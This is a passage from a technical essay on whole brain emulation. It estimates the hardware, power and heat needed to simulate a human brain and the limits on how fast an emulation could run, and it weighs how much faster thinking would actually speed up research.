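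The mouse cortex simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had far fewer neurons than Fudan's simulation but represented each in much greater biophysical detail. Each Fugaku node handled about 62 neurons, while each of Fudan's graphics processors handled about 6 million. At 62 neurons per node, a human brain would need about 1.4 billion nodes just to match the speed of the Fugaku run. The mouse model's wiring must have come mostly from statistics, because the largest published synapse-level map of mouse tissue covers only about 0.2% of the mouse brain.

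Smaller human models rely on statistics in the same way. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes models of one human hemisphere with millions of neurons, whose long-range connections also come from diffusion imaging. The largest models wired from a complete map of synapses are of the fly, with about 160,000 neurons, roughly one 500,000th of the number in a human brain. The human-scale runs are good evidence that computers can update 86 billion simple neurons, but they do not show that anyone can simulate the wiring of a real human brain.

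### Power and neuromorphic hardware

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 chips needed to hold the synapses at level 4 could draw 70 megawatts, 3.5 million times as much as the brain. Chips that mostly store data would draw less than their maximum, but the 70 megawatts leaves out cooling and the network. Reading every synapse each millisecond in real time would take 2.4 million chips, which could draw 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. According to an Allen Institute article, a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre.

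The Fudan run gives a similar picture. If each graphics processor drew 300 watts (an assumption, not a measurement), one second of brain time at the lowest firing rate would take

$$14{,}012 \times 300 \times 65 \approx 2.7 \times 10^8 \text{ joules}.$$

The brain uses 20 joules in the same time, about 14 million times less, and it has more synapses than the model.

Much of this difference comes from moving data, but arithmetic also takes a lot of energy. If $10^{15}$ synapses each receive one spike a second, the brain uses at most $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per spike received, even if all its energy goes to synapses. An H100 running at its peak of about $10^{15}$ operations per second uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation, which is at least about 35 times as much as the brain uses for everything it does when a spike reaches a synapse.

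Neuromorphic chips save energy in some of the ways the brain does, by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it and doing most of their work only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach could reduce the computing needed by a factor of a hundred or more. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic machines, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

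About 75 Hala Point machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 7,800 to hold $10^{15}$ synapses, because each machine has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron. Intel gives each machine's maximum power as 2,600 watts, so 7,800 of them would draw up to about 20 megawatts. That is less than a third of what the H100s could draw, but still a million times what the brain uses.

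Neuromorphic hardware can also run wiring measured from a real brain. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) simulates the fly connectome on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Other designs are only partly neuromorphic. The accelerators in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), for example, spread their memory across the chip.

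Updating neurons only when spikes occur saves computing only if the brain model is simple. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so a chip has to keep updating them between spikes. In a large network with many spikes, tracking them can also use up much of the computing saved. Lu and colleagues add that neuromorphic machines still have trouble with the brain's uneven long-range connections. If a faithful emulation has to include glia, gap junctions and diffusing chemicals, the chip would also have to update these continuously, and one built around simple spiking neurons might be of little use.

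## How fast could an emulated brain run?

Nobody has shown a network with as many neurons as a human brain running in real time. The Fudan model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Its speed-up factor $k$, the number of seconds of brain time simulated per second of outside time, was about 0.015. Several writers still expect emulated people to think thousands or millions of times faster than living ones.

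### The argument for fast minds

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the step from brains to machine intelligence as an "emulation argument":

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

He concludes that such intelligence will exist within centuries, unless a disaster prevents it or people decide not to build it.

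Chalmers thinks biology supports the claim that the brain is a machine, since every organ seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. He expects emulation to be possible because a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. He answers Penrose's objection about quantum effects by saying that engineers could build a machine that uses the same effects. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour for this argument, so critics who deny that an emulation would have a mind can still accept the conclusion. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical helps control the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

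Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so in his view an emulation does not become more intelligent by running faster. Beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent either. But he thinks emulated brains on fast hardware might find another route to greater-than-human intelligence much sooner than people would.

He also describes a "speed explosion", which he traces to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs that run on the latest machines. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and so on:

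$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's argument implies that speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He notes that Yudkowsky's original article is now labeled "obsolete".

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example, in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is an emulation on fast hardware. At a speedup of $k = 10{,}000$, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right (four hours at $k = 10{,}000$ is about four and a half years), but Bostrom takes these speeds as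 given in this passage.

Yudkowsky argues that it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without any exotic form of computing, because neurons give off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as thermodynamics requires. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) uses the same factor, at which a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one week.

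The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, because so much of a brain's work happens in parallel. On this view, anyone who could afford a thousand emulations at normal speed could instead run one a thousand times faster.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

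A fast neuron fires a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip's clock ticks a few billion times, about ten million times as often. Much of the appeal of these estimates comes from this comparison, but an emulation would run ten million times faster than a brain only if a single tick were enough for the machine to simulate everything that happens in the brain between two spikes.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a more careful version of the comparison. It supposes that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. With transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire 100 times a second, the speed-up is

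$$\frac{10^9}{100 \times 1{,}000} = 10{,}000.$$

The supplement says this is meant to show how fast human-style thinking could go in principle, with as much of the calculation as possible built into fixed circuits, and is not an estimate for simulating a real neuron in detail.

The assumption counts only operations that must run one after another. Suppose a neuron must add inputs from 10,000 synapses. This takes 9,999 additions, but a machine with enough adders can add the inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 14 rounds. The number of rounds limits the speed, while the number of additions determines how much hardware and energy the machine needs. The supplement may well be right that a neuron's work needs no more than about 1,000 operations in series.

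An emulation could benefit from this only if every neuron and synapse had its own circuit. If each of $10^{15}$ synapses took 100 transistors, the machine would need $10^{17}$ transistors, as many as in 1.25 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In today's simulations, many neurons share each processor instead. Each graphics processor in the Fudan run had to work through millions of neurons, which is why the simulation ran slower than real time despite the chips' gigahertz clocks.

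### The time left for each step

A digital simulation advances in small steps of brain time. To run $k$ times faster than real time, the computer must finish each step of length $\Delta t$ within $\Delta t / k$ of outside time. Similarly, a spike that takes a millisecond to travel along an axon must reach its target in the computer within $1/k$ milliseconds.

| Speed-up, $k$ | Time to compute a 0.1 ms step | Ticks of a 5 gigahertz clock | Distance light travels during a 1 ms axon delay |
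|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 500,000 | 300 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 500 | 300 metres |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 50 | 30 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.5 | 30 centimetres |

Fetching one number from a computer's main memory can take close to 100 nanoseconds, so at $k = 1{,}000$ a single fetch could use up the whole step. Engineers can avoid this by keeping data in small, fast memories beside the circuits that use it. At $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, the step is shorter than one tick of the processor's clock. The spiking models of level 4 can use steps of one simulated millisecond, but at this speed each step still lasts only five ticks.

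A program can also jump from one spike to the next instead of advancing in fixed time steps. This doesn't help much in a densely connected brain. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second has a spike arriving every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the gaps between spikes are about as short as the fixed steps.

In general, if a model needs $s$ steps per second of brain time and each step takes $n$ clock ticks in series, a clock of frequency $f$ allows at most

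$$k = \frac{f}{s\,n}.$$

At 5 gigahertz and 1,000 clock ticks per step, an emulation could run at most 5,000 times faster than life at level 4, and at most 500 times faster at levels 5 to 8, where the roadmap assumes 10,000 steps per simulated second. Adding processors cannot raise these limits. At level 10, which follows individual molecules, the roadmap assumes $10^{15}$ steps per simulated second. Even at one tick per step, that emulation would run 200,000 times slower than life.

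Chalmers's argument that emulation is possible does not by itself support a large speed-up. His main reason is that a computer can simulate the brain's physics as closely as necessary, but an emulation that had to simulate every molecule would be extremely slow. A fast emulation depends on scale separation, which would let the computer ignore the molecules.

Faster clocks are unlikely to speed up emulation much, because the clock speeds of commercial chips have barely risen in twenty years. Custom circuits that finish each step in fewer clock cycles are more promising, and analogue circuits do not compute in steps.

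### How large the machine can be

No signal can travel faster than light, so the last column of the table gives the maximum distance in the machine between two neurons with a one-millisecond delay between them. In practice the limits are tighter, because signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delay. A message in the CerebroSim run took a microsecond to travel a single hop, which at $k = 1{,}000$ would use up the whole millisecond of brain time.

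Engineers can ease the problem by arranging the machine like a brain, with neighbouring neurons on neighbouring chips. Nearby neurons have the shortest delays but would also have the shortest distances to cover. If axons carry signals at speed $v$, the brain has width $L_b$ and the computer has width $L_c$, then

$$k \le \frac{c}{v} \cdot \frac{L_b}{L_c},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and a brain is about 15 centimetres wide. A computer 100 metres wide could therefore reach about 4,500, and one the size of a brain could reach 3 million. Slower axons would allow more.

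Stretching the delays to suit the machine would change the emulation, because learning at some synapses depends on the exact timing of spikes. Gap junctions and electrical fields act almost instantly, so the chips that handle them have to be very close together.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and their collaborators want to design a neuromorphic computer with as many neurons as the human cerebral cortex, in a box that takes up two square metres. They calculate that it could run 250,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a brain. Light would take about 5 nanoseconds to cross the box, which is equivalent to 1.2 milliseconds of brain time at the lower speed and nearly 5 milliseconds at the higher speed. Many long connections in the cortex have delays at least this long, so distance alone doesn't rule the plan out. But nobody has built this machine, and existing devices are much smaller.

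### Power and heat

Running twice as fast means doing twice as many operations each second. If the energy per operation stays the same, the power is

$$P = kE,$$

where $E$ is the energy needed to simulate one second of brain time.

| What the energy figure comes from | Real time | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain | 20 watts | 20 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| H100 chips that read a synapse only when a spike arrives | 1.7 megawatts | 1.7 gigawatts | 1,700 gigawatts |
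| The Fudan run, assuming 300 watts per processor | 270 megawatts | 270 gigawatts | 270,000 gigawatts |
| H100 chips that read every synapse each millisecond | 1.7 gigawatts | 1,700 gigawatts | 1.7 million gigawatts |
| The roadmap's level 5 estimate, at an H100's best efficiency | 7 gigawatts | 7,000 gigawatts | 7 million gigawatts |

A thousandfold speed-up on present chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts of electricity for a less detailed model, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A more detailed model would need about twice the world's average generation of 3,500 gigawatts. The 1.7-gigawatt estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the chips read scattered synapses at their full rated speed.

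The same case gives some support to Hanson's claim about cost. Reading the synapses in real time needs the bandwidth of only 2,400 chips, but storing them takes 100,000. The chips needed to store the emulation could therefore, in theory, run it at up to about 40 times real time. Above that speed, the number of chips rises in proportion to $k$, as Hanson expects, until message delays limit the emulation's speed. Below it, slowing the emulation saves electricity but not hardware, unless the synapses can move to cheaper and slower memory.

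All this power turns into heat. Removing 1.7 gigawatts by evaporation would take about three-quarters of a tonne of water every second. Power stations already get rid of heat on this scale, so at $k = 1{,}000$ cooling is expensive but possible.

Faster emulations are much harder to cool. When $k$ rises tenfold, the machine produces ten times as much heat, but its width has to shrink to a tenth for spikes to arrive on time. Its volume falls to a thousandth, so each cubic centimetre has to get rid of 10,000 times as much heat.

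A sphere 30 centimetres across that emulated a brain at a million times biological speed would produce 20 megawatts of heat, even if it were as energy-efficient as the brain. That is about 70 megawatts per square metre of surface, slightly more than the Sun's surface emits, so coolant would have to flow through the inside. About 100 litres of water a second, warmed by 50 degrees, could carry the heat away, but the channels would take up room that the circuits need. Present chips use too much energy for a machine of that size and speed to be possible.

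### Landauer's bound

Better hardware could use far less energy per operation, but not without limit. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer that erases one bit of information has to give off at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at room temperature, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. The brain uses at most about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules each time a spike reaches a synapse, some 7 million times this minimum. This is the basis of Yudkowsky's millionfold figure. If the work of a synapse amounted to erasing one bit, a perfect machine could do it a million times faster and still use less power than the brain.

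A synapse does more than that. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the simple bound applies only to a switch that takes forever or gives the wrong answer half the time. A standard estimate for a switch with error probability $p$ is

$$E \approx k_B T \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is Landauer's bound. At one error in $10^{15}$, it is about $1.4 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, or 50 times as much. Cannell also says that a synapse works like an analogue multiplier, which needs far more energy than a single switch, and that most of the energy in any computer is used to move data. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a direct reply to *Brain Efficiency*.

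With limited power, an emulation's speed depends heavily on how much computation each synapse requires. A digital circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 logic gates. If each gate used $1.4 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, one multiplication would take about $7 \times 10^{-16}$ joules, roughly a thirtieth of what the brain uses per spike received. At one multiplication per spike, a machine limited to the brain's 20 watts could run only about 30 times faster than a biological brain, and the energy used by wires and memory would lower that figure. Simpler, less precise circuits would allow higher speeds.

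But an emulation could use more than 20 watts. At 20 megawatts, the energy used by those gates would allow $k$ to reach 30 million, so other limits would apply first. Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy for a calculation but doesn't limit its speed. Hardware is also far from reaching that bound, since an H100 uses about 240 million times the minimum energy for each operation.

Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the bound. But it is poorly suited to fast emulations, because a reversible circuit must run slowly to waste little energy.

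### Why larger is easier than faster

Computer scientists distinguish two ways of using more processors. Weak scaling aims to solve a proportionally larger problem in the same time, such as simulating a larger brain. Strong scaling aims to solve the same problem in less time, which is what simulating the same brain faster requires.

Suppose one step of the model takes $W$ seconds of processor time, which $M$ processors share equally. After each step they spend $L$ seconds exchanging spikes, however many processors there are. Then

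$$k = \frac{\Delta t}{W/M + L}.$$

Suppose each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds, each exchange of spikes between processors takes one microsecond, and the network needs 0.1 seconds of processor time per step (a made-up figure). A thousand processors would then give a $k$ of about 1, ten thousand about 9, a hundred thousand 50, and a million about 91. No number of processors could reach 100. If every spike takes at least a millisecond of simulated time to arrive, the processors can exchange spikes once every ten steps, which raises the limit to 1,000.

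If the network grows with the machine instead, $W/M$ stays the same, and so does $k$, as long as each processor doesn't have to exchange messages with many more of the others. Most of the brain's connections are short, which makes this condition easier to meet.

Early large simulations fit this pattern. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 model of 22 million neurons, each with six compartments. Its performance grew in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, with 23% overhead at 8,192, but it took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. At that speed, the processors spend most of their time calculating, so delays in sending messages hardly matter. A 2007 simulation of 8 million much simpler neurons ran only ten times slower than real time, partly because its programmers combined all the spikes from one node to another into a single message.

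A faster emulation must also carry more internal communication per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's internal communication at between $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ and $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS, the number of network links a computer can follow per second. The best supercomputers have passed $10^{14}$ TEPS, so they are within this range. A thousandfold speed-up would need $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{17}$ TEPS. These figures depend on treating a spike at a synapse as one link followed, which leaves out any chemical signals.

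### Speeds that researchers have measured

A small model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014 has become a standard test of simulation speed. It represents the neurons under about one square millimetre of sensory cortex, using some 77,000 simple spiking neurons and 300 million synapses of fixed strength. Different groups have run the same network, so their results are easier to compare than most.

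| System | Year | Speed-up, $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small processors | 2018 | 0.05 |
| NEST, simulation software, on a computer cluster | 2018 | 0.3 |
| One graphics processor | 2018 | 0.5 |
| SpiNNaker with reorganised software | 2020 | 1 |
| NEST on newer processors | 2022 | Between 1 and 2 |
| IBM's INC-3000, built from FPGAs | 2022 | 4 |
| neuroAIx, built from FPGAs | 2023 | 20 |

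Sacha van Albada and colleagues compared SpiNNaker and NEST in 2018. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny ran the model on a graphics processor the same year. Oliver Rhodes and colleagues later got SpiNNaker to run in real time by changing how its processors divided the work, and Anno Kurth and colleagues got NEST to run slightly faster than real time. The fastest digital results come from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Arne Heittmann and colleagues used them in the IBM machine, and Kevin Kauth and colleagues used them in neuroAIx.

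Progress from 0.05 to 20 times real time in five years is impressive, but the later systems had hardware designed for this kind of problem. The network is also about 3 million times smaller than a brain with $10^{15}$ synapses. The neuroAIx system used 35 FPGA boards, so a human brain would need over 100 million of them, even if a larger machine ran just as fast. It probably wouldn't, because messages would have to travel across far more hardware.

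Larger networks have also run in real time or faster. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Intel claims that its Hala Point machine, at full capacity, can run 20 times faster than a brain, and up to 200 times faster with smaller networks. But Intel did not design the machine to model real brains, and it can hold far fewer synapses per neuron than a brain has.

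Analogue chips are much faster. In Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS systems, each neuron is a physical circuit whose voltage follows roughly the same equations as a real neuron's. The circuit's components are so small that its voltage changes faster than a real neuron's, by a factor of about ten thousand in the first version and about a thousand in the current one. All the circuits run at once, and no processor has to calculate their voltages step by step, so adding neurons to a chip does not slow the others down.

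The components of a BrainScaleS chip fix its speed, so it can't run in real time. Small manufacturing differences make supposedly identical neurons behave differently, so researchers have to calibrate them. Each current chip has only 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so $10^{15}$ synapses would take more than 7 billion chips. Those chips would also have to exchange spikes a thousand times faster than a brain does, over ordinary digital links with the same delays as any other computer's. BrainScaleS is good evidence that simple electronic neurons can run a thousand times faster than biological ones, but not that a whole brain of them could.

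### What each set of assumptions allows

The possible speed-up depends on the level of detail and the hardware. The figures for H100 chips are based on their theoretical peak performance, which real simulations rarely approach.

| Detail in the model | Hardware | Highest plausible $k$ | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, reading a synapse only when a spike arrives | 100,000 H100 chips | 40 | Memory bandwidth |
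| The same | 2.4 million H100 chips, drawing 1.7 gigawatts | 1,000 | Power and message delays |
| Level 4, reading every synapse each millisecond | 100,000 H100 chips | 0.04 | Memory bandwidth |
| Level 4, with a separate circuit for every neuron and synapse | Analogue or other custom hardware that nobody has built at this scale | 1,000 to perhaps 1,000,000 | Heat and distance |
| Level 5, using the roadmap's estimate | 100,000 H100 chips | 0.01 | Arithmetic |
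| Level 5, with 1,000 clock ticks per step | As many 5 gigahertz processors as necessary | 500 | Clock speed |
| Level 6, updating slow chemicals ten times a second | 12.5 million H100 chips, drawing about 9 gigawatts | 1 | Arithmetic and memory |
| Level 10 | As many 5 gigahertz processors as necessary | 0.000005 | Clock speed |

A thousandfold speed-up is therefore plausible if a spiking network model is enough. A millionfold speed-up also needs custom hardware at least as efficient as the brain, packed into a very small space. The experiments on glia and neuropeptides make it less likely that such a simple model would be faithful. They don't rule out high speeds, because a model might replace much of the chemistry with a few slow variables. But a circuit with fixed rules would be poorly suited to testing this, because its builders would need to know what to leave out before they made it.

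Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time. They noted that most simulations of their day ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than real time, but thought this was because researchers choose networks that fit their computers and runs short enough to finish in a reasonable time. Someone emulating a human cannot choose a smaller brain. If the first emulations also need more detail than later ones, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect, the first emulated person might think more slowly than a biological human.

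## What would running fast gain, and what would it cost?

To an emulation running $k$ times faster than a brain, everything outside its computer seems to happen $k$ times more slowly. A delay of $t$ seconds outside lasts $kt$ seconds of subjective time, which is time as the emulation counts it.

| Event outside | $k = 5$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a second to reply | 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
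| A computer program runs for an hour | 5 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| Cells grow overnight in a dish (12 hours) | 2.5 days | 1.4 years | 1,370 years |
| A year passes | 5 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

The emulation could pause itself while it waits. It would then not notice the delay, but it would get no work done either.

### Bodies and neighbours

The emulation's body and surroundings have to run at the same $k$ as its brain, because the brain corrects each movement using signals that return from the muscles and skin within tens of milliseconds. If the brain ran at $k = 1{,}000$ and the body at normal speed, a signal that should take 50 milliseconds would take 50 seconds of brain time. Engineers can speed up a simulated body by adding computing power. The roadmap's highest estimates for simulating a body and a world in real time add up to about 1,500 teraflops, so running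 both at $k = 1{,}000$ would take about 1.5 million teraflops, more than its estimate for running a spiking model of the whole brain in real time.

A robot body is much harder to speed up. To follow the same path $k$ times faster, an arm needs $k^2$ times the force and $k^3$ times the power, so moving 10 times faster takes 100 times the force and 1,000 times the power. At $k = 1{,}000$, a hand that normally moves at one metre per second would travel at about three times the speed of sound, and the forces would tear the arm apart. Gravity would not speed up, so for a mind running 1,000 times faster, a cup dropped from one metre would take seven and a half subjective minutes to land.

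In *The Age of Em*, Hanson proposes smaller bodies for faster emulations. His blog post *Fast Em Bosses* explains that small limbs naturally swing and vibrate faster than large ones, and that human reaction times suit limbs of human size. A body that is $k$ times smaller therefore suits a mind that is $k$ times faster, and an emulation at $k = 1{,}000$ would have a body one or two millimetres tall. Gravity would seem weaker to the emulation and wind stronger. A robot 1.7 millimetres tall takes 0.019 seconds to fall its own height, which would feel like 19 seconds. The emulation's brain would have to run on a computer nearby, and its body could not lift a test tube or speed up a chemical reaction.

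Distance also limits conversation. Two emulations can talk naturally if a signal can travel from one to the other and back within a normal reaction time $\tau$, about 0.1 seconds. At the speed of light $c$, they can be at most

$$D = \frac{c\,\tau}{2k}$$

apart. This gives 15 kilometres at $k = 1{,}000$, the same limit as Hanson's, and 15 metres at a million. He therefore expects emulations that work together to share a speed and a place. Speeds would cluster at standard values about eight times apart, with 1,000 as the typical speed, while emulations that often talk to people would run at close to human speed. If two emulations with different speeds needed to talk, the slower one could move to faster hardware for the meeting. These predictions assume that emulations are cheap and that they compete in markets with little regulation.

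### What fast thinking does for research

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. If thought makes up a fraction $f$ of a research project and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}.$$

| Share of the project that is thought | $k = 5$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
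| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 500 | 999 |

Suppose a project takes ten months, with nine months of thought and one month of waiting for experiments. At $k = 1{,}000$, the thought takes under seven hours but the experiments still take a month, so the project finishes in about a tenth of the time. Raising $k$ to a million would save only a few more hours.

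*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to science as a whole and lists tasks that faster thinking would not speed up, such as building telescopes and factories, collecting samples from the ocean floor, and certifying aircraft. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman) adds peer review and getting permission to use protected genomic data, which can take many months. It also includes the years it takes to train and hire scientists, but emulations could avoid most of that delay because people could copy an already trained researcher.

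Amdahl's law treats the non-thinking part as fixed, and this is the weakest point of the argument. Researchers run many experiments today because thinking of a way to avoid them would take too long. A mind with centuries to plan each experiment might need far fewer of them. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes the general point that published estimates of how much knowledge work must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum.

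In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement suggests that very fast minds could replace some experiments with simulations, find quicker tests that are just as reliable, run many rough tests in parallel, or measure many things at once and do the hard work of untangling the results afterwards. They could also build devices that perform experiments faster.

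Some evidence suggests that experiments can go faster. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reports of automated research. One chemical system ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times faster than people would have by hand. Another made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. A protein-engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. They conclude that future AI might speed up physical work by up to 25 times, but the eight senior researchers they interviewed were sceptical that experiments would speed up so much.

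If experiments also run $m$ times faster, the formula becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{f/k + (1-f)/m}.$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the 25-fold improvement would raise the speed-up from about 10 to 204. The 1.7-fold improvement in the 20-compound project would raise it only to 17. So the reply is right that tenfold is not a hard limit, but most of the further gain has to come from faster laboratories.

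Simulation can replace an experiment only where scientists already know the rules. A simulation based on the worm's wiring diagram, for example, would not have revealed its neuropeptide signals. Simulations also take time to run on computers outside the emulation, and speeding up the researcher does not speed up those computers.

Experiments in AI research are themselves computer programs, and the time they take to run could limit how much faster thought speeds up progress. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, from Forethought, reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant artificial researchers. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* disagrees, arguing that extra thought can replace more computing in AI research than in most fields. *Slow corporations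 as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company whose researchers have 50 times as much time, are 50 times as numerous and are all world-class, but have the same total computing. Its best guess is that the company would progress about 20 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the same result for $k = 50$ if 97% of the work is thought, though the guess also counts the benefit of more and better researchers.

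A fast mind can also work on other projects while it waits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on Gustafson's law, which concerns doing more work in the same time instead of finishing one job sooner. In the ten-month example, a mind at $k = 1{,}000$ could do the thinking for about 110 more projects during the month of waiting. Each project would still take at least a month, and together they would need 110 laboratories.

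### One fast copy or many slow ones

If Hanson is right that cost rises in proportion to speed, one emulation at $k = 1{,}000$ costs about as much as 1,000 copies at normal speed, and either gives 1,000 hours of thought per hour of real time.

Speeding up one emulation takes less memory than running more copies. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the computing it needs but leaves its memory about the same, whereas a second copy needs its own memory. The 100,000 H100 chips that hold one brain's synapses could in theory run a simple model at 40 times normal speed ($k = 40$), while forty copies at normal speed would need 4 million chips.

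That calculation leaves out the time spent on arithmetic and on sending messages. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, includes both and gives a top speed of about 5 times real time. The estimate assumes 20,000 H100s and more detailed neurons. Each chip would need about 11 microseconds to update its neurons. The model requires an update every 100 microseconds of brain time, so at $k = 10$ a chip would have only 10 microseconds per update. On these assumptions, anyone who wanted more than five hours of thought per hour would have to run more copies. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, each emulation would cost 40,000 dollars an hour, or 8,000 dollars per hour of thought at top speed.

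Whether one fast emulation or many copies at normal speed would be better depends on how much of the thinking has to happen in order. Suppose a proof needs 100 years of thought, 10% of which has to happen in order. One emulation at $k = 1{,}000$ would finish in about five weeks. A thousand copies at normal speed could share the other 90 years of work, but they would still need ten years for the part that has to happen in order. If that part were only 0.1% of the work, the copies would finish in about ten weeks.

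Copies working together have to explain their results to one another, which a single fast emulation avoids because it remembers everything it has done. Hanson therefore expects managers and programmers to run fast, and in *Fast Em Bosses* he imagines one very fast emulation filling the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation. He concedes that one mind doing many jobs would be less skilled at each and would lose time switching between them.

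For laboratory work, many copies running at normal speed are better than one emulation running fast. A thousand copies can each run an experiment, use ordinary equipment and talk to colleagues without long waits. But they would share the original person's blind spots, so a thousand copies of one scientist would probably have fewer ideas than a thousand different scientists.

Copying also matters more than speed in Hanson's predictions about the economy. He expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make new workers as fast as they make machines. He says running emulations faster should not add much to growth.

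### A thousand years in one year

The longest human life on record lasted 122 years. At $k = 1{,}000$ an emulation would pass that age in about six and a half weeks, and no evidence from biological people can show what would happen to its mind after that.

Even an error far smaller than the brain's noise would build up over such a long life if it were always in the same direction. A learning rule that weakened a group of synapses by 0.001% a day would reduce their strength by only 0.4% in a year, but by 31% in a century and 97% in a thousand years.

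Drift does not have to continue forever. If some other process in the model restored 1% of the lost strength each day, the loss would level off at about

$$\frac{0.001\%}{1\%} = 0.1\%.$$

Neurons have processes that keep their activity within limits, and a faithful emulation would need them too. But a model that left out slow processes, such as the growth of new neurons, could still pass a short test.

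*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the rules for how the brain changes are more delicate than the rules for how neurons fire. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. The paper therefore predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with a different temperament and way of learning. The comparison is reasonable, but it may understate the risk, because people on medication still have all the brain's other regulating processes.

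High speed would make drift easier to test. Researchers could run an emulation through a century in five weeks and see whether it stayed sane. But they would be experimenting on someone who had to live through that century, and beyond about 120 years they would have no human life to compare it with. If the first emulations run at or below normal speed, researchers won't be able to test them this way.

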